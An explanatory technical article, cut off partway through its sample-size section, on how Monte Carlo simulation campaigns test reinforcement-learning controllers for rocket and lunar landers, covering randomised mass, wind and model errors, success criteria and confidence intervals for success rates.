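# Monte Carlo testing of learned controllers under random mass, disturbance and model uncertainty, and what the success rates show

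## What does it mean to test a learned controller by random simulation?

In Monte Carlo testing, engineers run a control system many times in simulation, draw the uncertain conditions at random for each run, and count how often the system succeeds. Aerospace engineers have long used the method on rockets with conventional control laws, and researchers who train neural networks to steer vehicles now often offer it as their main evidence that the networks work. In one typical result, a network landed a simulated rocket in 96,656 of 100,000 attempts under random wind, thrust and sensor noise. Interpreting that success rate requires knowing what the network does, how it learned to do it, and which conditions the attempts covered.

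### The control loop

Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) trained and tested that network in *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty*. Their rocket starts tilted and falling, at a height of 900 to 1,300 units and 1,000 to 1,500 units to one side of a landing pad. These are the simulator's own length units, not metres. The rocket has to fly across to the pad, brake, and land gently.

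The *state* of the rocket is its full physical condition at one instant: position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates, remaining fuel, and how far the engine has spooled up. The controller receives only a *measurement*, here 29 numbers computed from noisy readings of altitude, speed, tilt and so on. These numbers don't include the wind or the true strength of the engine. The controller uses the measurement to choose a *command*, which sets the engine on or off and, for each of two tilt axes, applies a push one way, the other way, or none, giving 18 combinations. A *disturbance* is anything that moves the rocket without a command from the controller, such as steady wind, turbulence or a gust.

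The controller turns the latest measurement into a command twenty times per simulated second, and each command changes the motion that produces the next measurement. This feedback loop lets the controller resist a wind it cannot measure. A gust pushes the rocket off course, the drift appears in the next few measurements, and the controller tilts the rocket to counter it. The loop also makes testing harder, because one late correction changes every measurement that follows. Checking the network's commands against stored data therefore misses most of what matters. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, criticize traditional spacecraft testing because it often relies on pre-recorded data and so cannot show how a decision affects the vehicle later on.

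### How training sets the network

An engineer writes the rule that a conventional controller follows. The most common kind, the PID controller, computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a gain that the engineer picks. A learned controller uses a rule, usually a neural network, that turns measurements into commands and gets its parameters from training. The rocket's network is small by current standards, with two layers of 128 units, but it still has about 21,000 parameters, far too many to choose by hand.

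Reinforcement learning finds the network's parameters by trial and error. The network flies the simulated rocket, a formula called the reward scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chowdhury and Joshi's reward gives points for getting closer to the pad and deducts them for flying too fast to brake in the remaining distance, for firing the engine and for taking time. It also gives a large bonus for landing and a large penalty for crashing.

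In each round of the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, eight copies of the simulation run until they have produced 4,096 decisions in total. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The algorithm then makes decisions that turned out better than predicted more probable in similar situations, and those that turned out worse less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift any probability by more than about a fifth in one round. Training took 16 million decisions, or nearly 4,000 rounds.

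After training, the controller's parameters stay fixed. Hobbs and colleagues note that a trained control network is typically deterministic, meaning that identical measurements produce identical commands. In that case, only the simulated world varies from one test to the next. The reward, which was used to train the controller, is no longer needed. A good average reward does not show how many rockets landed, so Chowdhury and Joshi measure landings in a separate evaluation rather than inferring them from the training curves.

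A network trained in one fixed simulation also learns that simulation's quirks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026), for example, the best network, trained only under nominal conditions, beat an industry-standard PID controller under those conditions but generalised poorly when the spacecraft started at a different attitude.

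The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each training run new physical parameters without revealing them to the network, so the network has to find behaviour that works across the whole range. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) identifies this repeated sampling as the difference from older, related methods in robust control, which fixed their sampled parameters at the outset. For the rocket at full weather severity, thrust varies by 6% either way, air density by 15% and drag by 25%, and commands may arrive up to two simulation frames late.

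Varying the physical parameters during training does seem to help. Fabisch and colleagues retrained their networks while varying the spacecraft's mass between 1,312 and 1,968 kg, along with its inertia, starting attitude and flap actuator speed. Over 100 random test conditions, three separately trained networks completed the trajectory in 98, 99 and 100 cases, against 79 for the PID controller. Randomisation may lower the reward during training, however. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a quadrotor balancing an inverted pendulum, with mass, inertia and motor response each scaled by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The network trained with randomisation earned less reward than the fixed-parameter network while learning (398 against 428), but more on 1,000 randomised test episodes (643 against 440). Scores varied by roughly 200 from episode to episode, so the gap is clear in the averages but would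 be much less clear in any single pair of flights.

Domain randomisation and Monte Carlo testing are easy to confuse because they can use the same simulator and even the same ranges. Domain randomisation uses random draws to change the network during training, while Monte Carlo testing uses them only to measure how the network performs.

### From one rollout to a success rate

A *rollout* is one simulated run from start to finish, with one random draw of all the uncertain quantities. Some of these, like the rocket's thrust and drag factors, stay fixed for the whole run. Others vary during the flight. Turbulence changes at every frame, and a gust may begin at any moment. A *test campaign* is the full set of rollouts.

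The vocabulary varies between fields. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, use "rollout", "episode" and "experiment" interchangeably. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, call a single simulated flight a "sample" and the entire set a "run", so their one run of 2,000 samples is a campaign of 2,000 rollouts.

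The *test distribution* is the probability distribution from which the campaign draws its masses, winds, starting positions and other uncertain quantities. The *success criterion* is the rule for labelling each rollout a success or a failure. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket succeeds if it touches down within 16 units of the pad's centre, descending no faster than 0.2 units per frame and drifting sideways no faster than 0.25, regardless of how far it is leaning.

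With these in place the arithmetic is short. Let X stand for everything random in one rollout, and let Y(X) equal 1 if that rollout meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The *success probability* p is the expectation of Y, its average over the whole test distribution:

p = E[Y(X)] = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success)

Nobody knows p. The *success rate* estimates it by the average over n independent rollouts:

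p̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

For the rocket, p̂ is 96,656 divided by 100,000, or 96.656%. A second campaign with new random draws would give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval indicates how much the figure is likely to vary. People who work on rare accidents usually count failures instead. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) sets Y to 1 for a failure and estimates the failure probability, 1 − p, in the same way.

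The success probability p depends on the simulator, the test distribution and the success criterion as well as the controller. About 15% of the rocket's rollouts had calm weather, and the rest were spread evenly over a severity scale from 0 to 1. The network landed the rocket 98.84% of the time in calm weather and 88.07% of the time in the top fifth of the scale. Testing the same network only in that top fifth would therefore have given a success rate of about 88%. Chowdhury and Joshi write that their own figure "does not establish success probability outside that distribution".

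### Why sample at all

Testing a learned controller by random simulation means running it many times, with the mass, disturbances and model errors drawn at random, and counting how often it succeeds. Testers do this because the chance of success is usually hard to calculate directly. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam faced a similar problem in 1946, when he tried to calculate the chance of winning a game of solitaire. After much combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins.

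If the vehicle and its controller are both linear and the disturbances follow a bell curve, textbook formulas give the spread of the landing points from the spread of the inputs. The rocket doesn't meet these conditions, because drag grows with the square of airspeed, the engine request is either on or off, commands arrive late, and a neural network is part of the control loop. A successful flight lasts 26 seconds on average, or about 1,560 simulation frames, each with its own turbulence, so X contains thousands of random numbers. No known formula identifies which combinations of them lead to a landing on the pad.

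Sampling only requires running the simulation and checking the result, so it needs no such formula. Its precision depends on the number of rollouts and on p, and does not get worse when each rollout contains thousands of random quantities instead of three.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The alternative to black-box testing is formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets its requirements in every case that a mathematical model allows. Corso and colleagues note that such proofs are possible for small networks, whose weights a program can analyse, but generally not for large ones. The rocket's network is small, but a proof about its landings would have to track the rocket's motion through about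 500 consecutive decisions, with random disturbances at every step. Hobbs and colleagues still describe formal methods for neural control as limited to small state spaces and short time horizons.

### What the random draws stand for

A campaign draws all its uncertain quantities in the same way, without distinguishing between two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is random variation from one flight to the next. Hanson and Beard give the example of wind, which will be different on the second flight than on the first. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance of a quantity that has one true value. Their example is the lift moment coefficient, an aerodynamic property of the vehicle that hardly changes between flights but that the engineers do not know exactly.

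The same 97% success rate can mean different things depending on what causes the failures. If gusts cause all of them, an operator can expect to lose about three flights in every hundred. If they all come from drag values in the worst 3% of the assumed range, the real rocket will either land every time or crash every time, because it has only one drag coefficient. In that case, the 97% is how confident the engineers are that they have built a rocket that lands.

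Chowdhury and Joshi's campaign mixes both kinds of uncertainty, since they redraw the drag factor as well as the gusts for each rollout. Their analysis suggests that the weather matters most. Mean wind speed correlated most strongly with failure, and several of the hardware uncertainties showed no clear association with it once the analysis controlled for the other variables. Their 96.656% success rate is therefore probably closer to a frequency over flights than to a degree of confidence about one vehicle, at least inside the simulator. They also say that they based their ranges on engineering judgement about the model and did not calibrate them with flight data.

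### Estimating a probability and searching for a failure

The tests described so far estimate how often a controller fails. A tester can also ask whether anything can make it fail and, if so, what. Uesato and colleagues call the first task "risk estimation" and the second "failure search". Corso and colleagues divide the search into falsification and most-likely failure analysis. In falsification, the tester looks for any sequence of disturbances that causes a failure, however unlikely. In most-likely failure analysis, the tester looks for the failure-causing sequence with the highest probability under the disturbance model.

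Airborne collision avoidance, where an onboard system tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close, has used both estimation and search. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe the estimation in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Engineers fit a statistical model of aircraft encounters to radar tracks, draw many encounters from it, and estimate the near-collision rate as the share in which the two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning method that searches for the most likely scenarios leading to such a near-collision, which an engineer can then replay and try to fix. The researchers ran it against prototypes of ACAS X, the new international standard system, and passed the results to its developers.

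The term "stress-testing" is used for both kinds of test. Katz and colleagues use it for the search, but it is also applied to large random campaigns with wide ranges and bad weather, which produce a rate. The two can be distinguished by how the test conditions were chosen. If a search algorithm chose them because they were dangerous, we learn from 50 failures in 100 rollouts that the controller has a weakness, but almost nothing about how often it will fail in service unless the analyst corrects for how the algorithm chose. It is also a mistake to treat a random campaign with no failures as a search that found none, because ordinary sampling can miss rare failures entirely, as Uesato and colleagues warn. Neither method examines every possible case, so neither produces a guarantee. Formal methods can, but only under the assumptions built into their models.

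## How is a randomised test set up, and what exactly is counted?

Before running any rollouts, testers must choose which quantities to vary, how far and in what combinations, and define what counts as success. These choices can change the success rate by ten percentage points even if the controller stays the same. We start with mass because its effect on a landing can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

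### Which quantities vary

Take a lander coming straight down with an engine whose full thrust is 1.5 times the lander's weight. Holding the lander up uses 1.0 of that, so the remaining 0.5 slows it at half the local acceleration of gravity, or 0.5 g. If the lander turns out 10% heavier, the same thrust is only 1.5/1.1 = 1.36 times its weight, and it brakes at about 0.36 g. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance

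d = v² / (2a)

so the heavier lander needs about 37% more distance to stop. On Earth, a lander falling at 50 m/s would need about 255 m at its expected mass and 350 m at the higher one. A controller that always started braking at 255 m would bring the heavier lander into the ground at about 26 m/s.

The effect of extra mass on stopping distance depends on how much thrust the engine has to spare. If maximum thrust is 1.2 times the vehicle's weight, an extra 10% of mass more than doubles the distance. In *DreamLander*, Nehma, Quinn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to land a simulated 15,000 kg vehicle on the Moon, with a maximum thrust of about 1.77 times its lunar weight. An extra 10% of mass would lengthen that lander's stopping distance by about 26%. Their tests randomise the starting position, velocity and attitude, and add sensor noise. They hold mass and inertia constant, even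 though the engine burns propellant, so they cannot show how well the network would land a heavier vehicle.

Chowdhury and Joshi do not randomise their rocket's mass either, but they vary its thrust by up to 6% in each direction. Their simulator works directly in accelerations, so 6% less thrust weakens the braking as much as 6.4% more mass would. Varying thrust only partly substitutes for varying mass, because a heavier rocket would also respond less to the wind and would probably turn more slowly.

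Tests of a real vehicle vary many more quantities than this. Hanson and Hall's *Learning About Ares I from Monte Carlo Simulation* lists those that NASA varied for its planned Ares I rocket, including dry masses, centre of mass, inertia, propellant loads, sloshing, engine alignment, gyroscope errors, winds and the delay before the stages separate. The simulation left out aeroelastic effects, the interaction between air loads and a flexing structure, which other specialists analysed separately. Variation in a quantity cannot cause failures in a campaign that holds it at its expected value, so readers also need to know what was left out.

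### Ranges and shapes

Each varying quantity needs a range and a probability distribution over that range. *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026), which compares two conventional rocket-landing controllers, lists both in one table. Propellant mass follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%. Starting position does too, but its quoted 65 m is three standard deviations. The aerodynamic coefficients vary uniformly within 25% of their expected values. About a third of the propellant draws therefore fall outside the quoted figure, very few of the position draws do, and none of the aerodynamic draws can, which a "±" alone would not show.

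The shape of the probability distribution matters most near the edges of the range, where failures are likely to concentrate. If a coefficient varies uniformly within ±25%, one draw in five lies more than 20% from the expected value. If it follows a bell curve with three standard deviations equal to 25%, only about one draw in sixty does. A controller that failed on all of those draws and no others would have a failure rate about twelve times higher under the uniform distribution.

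Some ranges have an obvious physical source. In *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019), the initial mass varies between the lowest and highest values the spacecraft could have at the start of its descent. Other ranges are given as a plain tolerance, such as the 60 ± 4 tonnes in *Dual-Thrust Switching Analytical Guidance Algorithm for Powered Landing with Attitude Smoothness Optimization* (2026). This variation of about 7% either way can matter a good deal if the engine has little thrust to spare.

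### Fixed for the flight or changing during it

An error that lasts the whole flight is usually harder on a controller than one of the same size that keeps changing. *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026) includes both kinds of error in engine thrust, with a 3% bias for each run and 1% noise at each time step. Over a hundred steps, independent 1% errors average out to about 0.1%, while the bias stays at 3% until touchdown. Redrawing the bias at every step would make the test much easier, even though the table would still list it as 3%.

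Many disturbances fall between these extremes. Chowdhury and Joshi's turbulence carries over from one simulation frame to the next, according to

u(k+1) = a·u(k) + σ·√(1 − a²)·ε, with a = exp(−1/τ)

where u is the turbulent wind speed, σ its typical strength, ε a fresh random number from a standard bell curve, and τ the number of frames over which the turbulence loses its memory. They draw τ between 40 and 100 frames, or roughly one second. A push that lasts a second can carry the rocket off course, whereas pushes that changed independently sixty times a second would mostly cancel.

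Faults need separate treatment because they are rare and abrupt. *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks* (2025) tests small-body landings with an initial mass error and a chance at each time step that the engine temporarily stops thrusting. The lunar descent campaign with the 3% thrust bias also includes ten kinds of fault, among them engine shutoff and sensor failure, with a combined probability of about 2.5% per run. Its 1,000 runs would include about 25 faults, or two or three of each kind if all are equally likely, so crashing after every engine shutoff would hardly lower a controller's overall success rate.

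### Varying together or separately

Errors can compound. In the lander example, 10% extra mass adds 37% to the stopping distance and a 6% loss of thrust adds 22%, but both together add 77%. The success rate therefore depends on how often heavy landers and weak engines coincide. Both errors fall in their worst tenth in one rollout in a hundred if they are independent, and in one in ten if they always move together.

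*Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* treats all its uncertain quantities as independent. This is simple and often reasonable, but it can pair a heavier propellant load with a lower inertia, which is physically odd. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), which trains a robot to handle objects of 0.4 to 1.2 kg, avoids this by scaling each object's inertia with its mass. Chowdhury and Joshi link their quantities much more extensively, which affects all of their results.

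### A campaign of 100,000 landings

Chowdhury and Joshi's simulator runs at 60 frames per second and adds up the accelerations on the rocket in each frame. Gravity pulls down at 0.007 units per frame squared, and the engine pushes in the direction of the rocket's nose at a nominal 0.020. This engine acceleration grows by up to 15% as fuel burns, to represent the rocket getting lighter. Air drag depends on the rocket's speed relative to the wind, and the drag coefficient is four times larger broadside than nose-on. Leaning therefore changes the drag on the rocket as well as the direction of its thrust.

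A single number, the weather severity, sets the size of the vehicle and sensor errors as well as the weather. At its maximum of 1, the simulator draws the individual quantities from these ranges:

| Quantity | Range at severity 1 | During a rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wind | 0.6 to 1.5 units per frame | Fixed, with slow drift and growth with height |
| Horizontal turbulence (σ) | 0.10 to 0.25 units per frame | Changes every frame |
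| Gust strength | 0.6 to 1.35 units per frame | Gusts start at random and last 60 to 160 frames |
| Air density | ±15% | Fixed scale factor |
| Drag | ±25% | Fixed scale factor |
| Thrust | ±6% | Fixed scale factor |
| Thrust direction | ±0.6° on each axis | Fixed |
| Response to tilt commands | ±10% | Fixed |
| Engine lag | 0 to 2.5 frames | Fixed |
| Command delay | 0 to 2 frames | Fixed |
| Sensor noise | Grows with severity | Changes during the flight |

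For scale, the strongest mean wind is six times the sideways speed that the rocket may have at touchdown.

The hard cases came up rarely, which the ranges alone do not show. The command delay ranged from 0 to 2 frames, but 74,725 rollouts had no delay, 20,089 had one frame and only 5,186 had two. The success rate fell from 97.76% with no delay to 88.27% with two frames. The mean wind exceeded 1.2 units per frame in only 3% of rollouts. The rocket landed in 68.10% of those rollouts, and they account for 29% of all failures in the campaign.

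Of the 3,344 failed rollouts, 3,237 ended in touchdowns that broke at least one rule, and 107 ran out of time. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% range of 96.543% to 96.766% for the 96.656% success rate. This range accounts only for random variation among rollouts of this one trained network. Training again from a different random start could produce a network with a different success rate.

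A single severity level sets the wind, turbulence, sensor noise and vehicle errors, so all four reach the top fifth of the scale together in about 17% of rollouts. If each had its own severity level, that would happen in fewer than one rollout in a thousand. The campaign therefore contains thousands of flights in which all four are severe, but none that combine strong wind with perfect sensors, or calm air with a weak engine.

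It also becomes hard to tell which disturbance causes the failures. The success rate falls from 98.92% in the lightest turbulence to 84.95% in the heaviest. Yet in the regression where mean wind is the strongest correlate of failure, turbulence has no clear association with the outcome, and stronger gusts are associated with better odds of landing. Gusts are unlikely to help, so the regression probably cannot separate their effect from that of the wind that rises with them.

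Surprisingly, the odds of landing improve when wind speed changes more steeply with height. The physical explanation is that the simulator sets the mean wind at a height of 300 units, so a steeper profile means less wind near the ground. At 30 units, the wind is about 79% of its speed at 300 units under the gentlest profile and 50% under the steepest.

### The same controller under different weather

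The breakdown by severity carries more information than the overall rate:

| Severity | Rollouts | Landings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 15,041 | 98.84% |
| 0 to 0.2 | 17,059 | 16,857 | 98.82% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 16,936 | 16,780 | 99.08% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16,825 | 16,658 | 99.01% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 17,097 | 16,467 | 96.32% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 16,865 | 14,853 | 88.07% |

The success rate stays near 99% up to a severity of 0.6, then falls to 84.93% in the top tenth of the scale. The data do not show what the rate would be at severities above 1.

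The overall rate is an average of these six rates, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

where each r is the success rate in one band and each w is that band's share of the rollouts. Anyone with the table can change the weights and recompute the result, as long as the conditions within each band stay the same. If an operator never launched above a severity of 0.6, the first four rows would apply, with 65,336 landings in 66,038 rollouts, or 98.9%. That is almost 11 percentage points above the 88.07% for severities over 0.8, a gap about fifty times the width of the Wilson interval. Even a modest change is enough to leave the interval. Dropping the calm rollouts and keeping everything else gives 96.26%.

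So the narrow interval shows only how precisely the campaign measured success under one particular mix of weather.

Hanson and Beard note that when a launch vehicle campaign pools every uncertainty, the overall success rate can be satisfactory even if a heavy, slow version of the rocket succeeds much less often. They recommend separate campaigns for a heavy, slow model and a light, fast one.

Changing a condition that a campaign held fixed can also have a large effect. Nehma and colleagues ran 100 landings with the target at the centre of their simulated terrain, and 92 succeeded. When they moved the target about 11 m and ran another 100, 81 succeeded. They attribute the drop to uneven ground, because under the network's control the lander tends to hover low and then slide sideways towards the target, so it can touch the terrain too early.

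### What counts as a landing

Success criteria for landing differ in what they check as well as in how strict they are:

| Study | Distance from target | Speed | Tilt | Rotation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Joshi | 16 units | 0.2 units per frame down, 0.25 sideways | No limit | No limit |
| Nehma and colleagues | 2 m | 0.3 m/s | No limit | No limit |
| *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* | 10 m | 1 m/s sideways | 5° | 1° per second |

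Nehma and colleagues also set a condition on how long the legs have been in contact with the ground. The TeamIndus criteria include rotation rates at touchdown, along with the propellant and altitude left at the end of the approach phase.

Chowdhury and Joshi's campaign set no tilt limit for a successful landing. One of their successful rockets touched down leaning at 50.71°, and a tall rocket at that angle would almost certainly fall over. They also removed the running penalty for tilt in the last stage of training, because their network has to lean the rocket to fly it sideways. They point out that their success rate is not a rate of upright landings.

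They also give no estimate of how many landings would pass a 10° limit, since an exact count requires checking each rollout, but their summary statistics give an upper bound. Among the 96,656 successful landings, the 95th percentile of tilt was 10.149°, so about 5% tilted further than that. Counting those as failures leaves at most about 91,800 successes in 100,000 rollouts, a rate of 91.8%, and raises the number of failures from 3,344 to more than 8,000. A 5° limit would cut the success rate further, probably by a lot, since the average tilt among the successful landings was 4.93°.

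The criterion can also understate how well a controller would perform in some uses. Of the 3,237 failed touchdowns, 2,677 met both speed limits and only missed the pad. On open, level ground where any landing spot would do, the same flights would count as 99.33% successful. The 91.8% and 99.33% figures apply different criteria to the same flights, and neither is the true success rate. A tester should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

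A pass-or-fail rule also discards the margin by which each run passed. In *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight*, both controllers met every requirement in all 500 of their runs, so their success rates are identical. However, the touchdown data show that one controller came extremely close to exceeding the sideways speed limit in one run, while the other kept a larger margin. Testers who save the position, speed, tilt and rotation rate at each touchdown can compare these margins and apply a stricter rule later without repeating the runs.

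### What a report has to state

To interpret a success rate, readers need to know which quantities varied, their ranges and distributions, whether each stayed fixed during a rollout, and which varied together. They also need to know the starting states, every threshold in the success rule, and how timeouts were treated. The results should give the number of rollouts and successes, overall and for each important condition.

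The list of randomised quantities has to describe what the software did, which may differ from what its designers intended. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a robot hand that learns to turn a cube. The training code drew a random friction and mass for the cube but overwrote both before updating the simulation, so every training run used a cube of 69.2 g with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The developers noticed and listed the two quantities as not randomised. If they had copied the ranges from their settings, readers would have thought the hand had been trained to handle different masses. The same mistake could be made just as easily in a test campaign, and nobody could detect it from the success rate.

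Raw counts help readers catch errors. Nehma and colleagues report 92 successful landings and 8 crashes in their first 100 runs, but give the success rate as 98%.

Comparing two controllers requires all of this information for both. In *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) tested a related network without weather and reported 99.98% success over 100,000 rollouts. Their success rule was stricter, with a 10° tilt limit and a maximum descent speed of 0.15 units per frame. They compared their network with an older one that had succeeded in 84% of landings in its original 100-rollout test but only 68.31% in theirs. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves. They describe the older network in one place as starting almost directly above the pad, and in another they blame its low score partly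 on the long distance it had to cross.

The success rule also seems to have differed between the two networks. The older network's descent speed at touchdown averaged 0.190 units per frame, with a standard deviation of 0.045. By Cantelli's inequality, at most about 56% of values with that mean and standard deviation can be at or below 0.15, the new network's limit. If those figures describe the same flights as the 68.31% success rate, many of the older network's successful landings must have exceeded that limit.

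## How many rollouts are needed, and how certain is the result?

A success rate varies by chance from one campaign to the next in the same way that the fraction of heads varies between series of coin tosses.

### The binomial model

Suppose every rollout succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. The number of successes K in n rollouts then follows the binomial distribution,

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

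where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n rollouts succeed.

This holds only if the rollouts are independent. A random number generator normally ensures that, but reusing inputs can make the rollouts dependent. If a tester flies each of 100 recorded wind profiles from 1,000 starting positions, and the wind decides most of the outcomes, the success rate from those 100,000 rollouts is nearly as uncertain as if there had been only 100.

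The controller must also stay the same. If an engineer retrains the network after a failure, the result is a different controller, and the earlier rollouts no longer count towards its success rate. Every rollout must draw its conditions from the same test distribution, although those conditions may vary widely. A light lander in calm air may be more likely to succeed than a heavy one in strong wind, but before the simulator draws the conditions, each rollout has the same probability p of success.

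Under these assumptions, the success rate p̂ = K/n typically differs from p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Chowdhury and Joshi's 100,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.057 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many rollouts.

When a controller rarely fails, the number of failures is a better guide to precision than the number of rollouts. The relative standard error of the failure rate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. The rocket's 3,344 failures give a relative error of 1.7%. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means 100,000 rollouts if one in a thousand fails and 100 million if one in a million does. At one in a million, testers usually need a method other than ordinary sampling.

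### Three intervals and where they fail

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true p in 95% of campaigns. The textbook version, the normal or Wald interval, treats the binomial distribution as a bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The normal interval works well for the rocket, but it is unreliable when nearly every rollout succeeds. One of Fabisch and colleagues' re-entry networks succeeded in 98 of 100 rollouts, which gives an interval of 95.3% to 100.7%, even though a success rate can't exceed 100%. Another succeeded in all 100, so its interval has zero width, but 100 rollouts can't prove that a network never fails.

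More rollouts do not reliably fix the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the normal interval's coverage, which is how often it contains the true value. When the true failure probability is 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 rollouts but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from campaigns with exactly one failure, about 15% of the total, whose interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 rollouts but stops just short of it with 592. Many textbooks allow the normal interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or below under this rule, even in very large samples.

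The Wilson interval corrects most of this with a small change. The normal interval uses the observed rate p̂ to estimate the standard error, so an observed rate of 100% gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's method goes through the candidate values of p instead, works out the standard error that each would imply, and keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

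centre = (K + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z√n / (n + z²) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The centre is the success rate that the campaign would have had with about two extra successes and two extra failures.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the value of p at which K or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which K or fewer successes would have that probability. The table gives all three intervals for the rocket, two of the re-entry networks, and Nehma and colleagues' first 100 lunar landings.

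| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | 86.7% to 97.3% | 85.0% to 95.9% | 84.8% to 96.5% |
| 98 of 100 | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% | 93.0% to 99.8% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 96.4% to 100% |
| 96,656 of 100,000 | 96.54% to 96.77% | 96.54% to 96.77% | 96.54% to 96.77% |

The choice makes no practical difference for the rocket and a large one for a perfect score in 100 runs.

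Statisticians disagree somewhat about whether to prefer the Wilson or the Clopper–Pearson interval. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson for small samples and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative", because it often captures the true value in well over 95% of campaigns. However, Wilson's coverage can fall well below 95% for very reliable controllers. When the failure probability is about 0.18/n, coverage drops to 83.8%, because a single failure is enough to push the whole interval above the true value. That error at least makes the controller look worse than it is. *MCPA* (2019), which applies random sampling to software analysis, compared the three intervals by experiment and found that only Clopper–Pearson kept its nominal coverage for every p. For a safety claim that rests on a handful of failures, Clopper–Pearson's extra width seems worth accepting.

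Testers should report their chosen interval for each part of the campaign as well as for the total, because the parts contain fewer rollouts. For the rocket, the margin is about ±0.5 percentage points in the top fifth of the severity scale, compared with ±0.11 for the whole campaign.

### When no rollout fails

A campaign without failures still limits how common failures can be. Let q = 1 − p be the failure probability. The chance that all N rollouts succeed is (1 − q)ᴺ, which shrinks as q grows. The upper 95% limit is the value of q at which a clean campaign would have only a 5% chance:

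(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so taking logarithms of both sides gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 2.996/N. Most people round this to 3/N and call it the *rule of three*.

| Rollouts, none failed | Upper limit on the failure probability | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.003% |

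The first row matters more often than one might expect. The lunar descent campaign may have had only two or three engine shutoffs. A controller that survived three shutoffs could still have a 63% chance of failing when the engine shuts off.

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Each of the two conventional rocket-landing controllers completed 500 runs without a failure, which limits its failure probability to about 0.6%. The true probabilities may be far lower, and they may differ greatly between the two controllers. 500 runs without a failure can't distinguish a controller that fails once in a thousand flights from one that fails once in a million.

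The same formula also gives the number of rollouts needed for a target failure rate. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026), which checks whether randomly drawn models of a physical system are stable, uses N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε, where N is the number of samples, ε is the largest acceptable failure probability and 1 − β is the confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one model in a thousand fails takes about 3,000 samples with no failures. A single failure would invalidate the claim because it raises the upper limit on the failure probability. With 1,000 rollouts, for example, one failure raises that limit from 0.30% to 0.47%.

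A "95% limit" on the failure rate can be one-sided or two-sided, so readers need to know which is being quoted. With no failures in N rollouts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/N by putting the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/N.

### Two answers to "how many?"

A tester planning a campaign does not yet know p and so cannot put it into the standard error. Control engineers often turn to Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any p:

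P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable chance of error, δ, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

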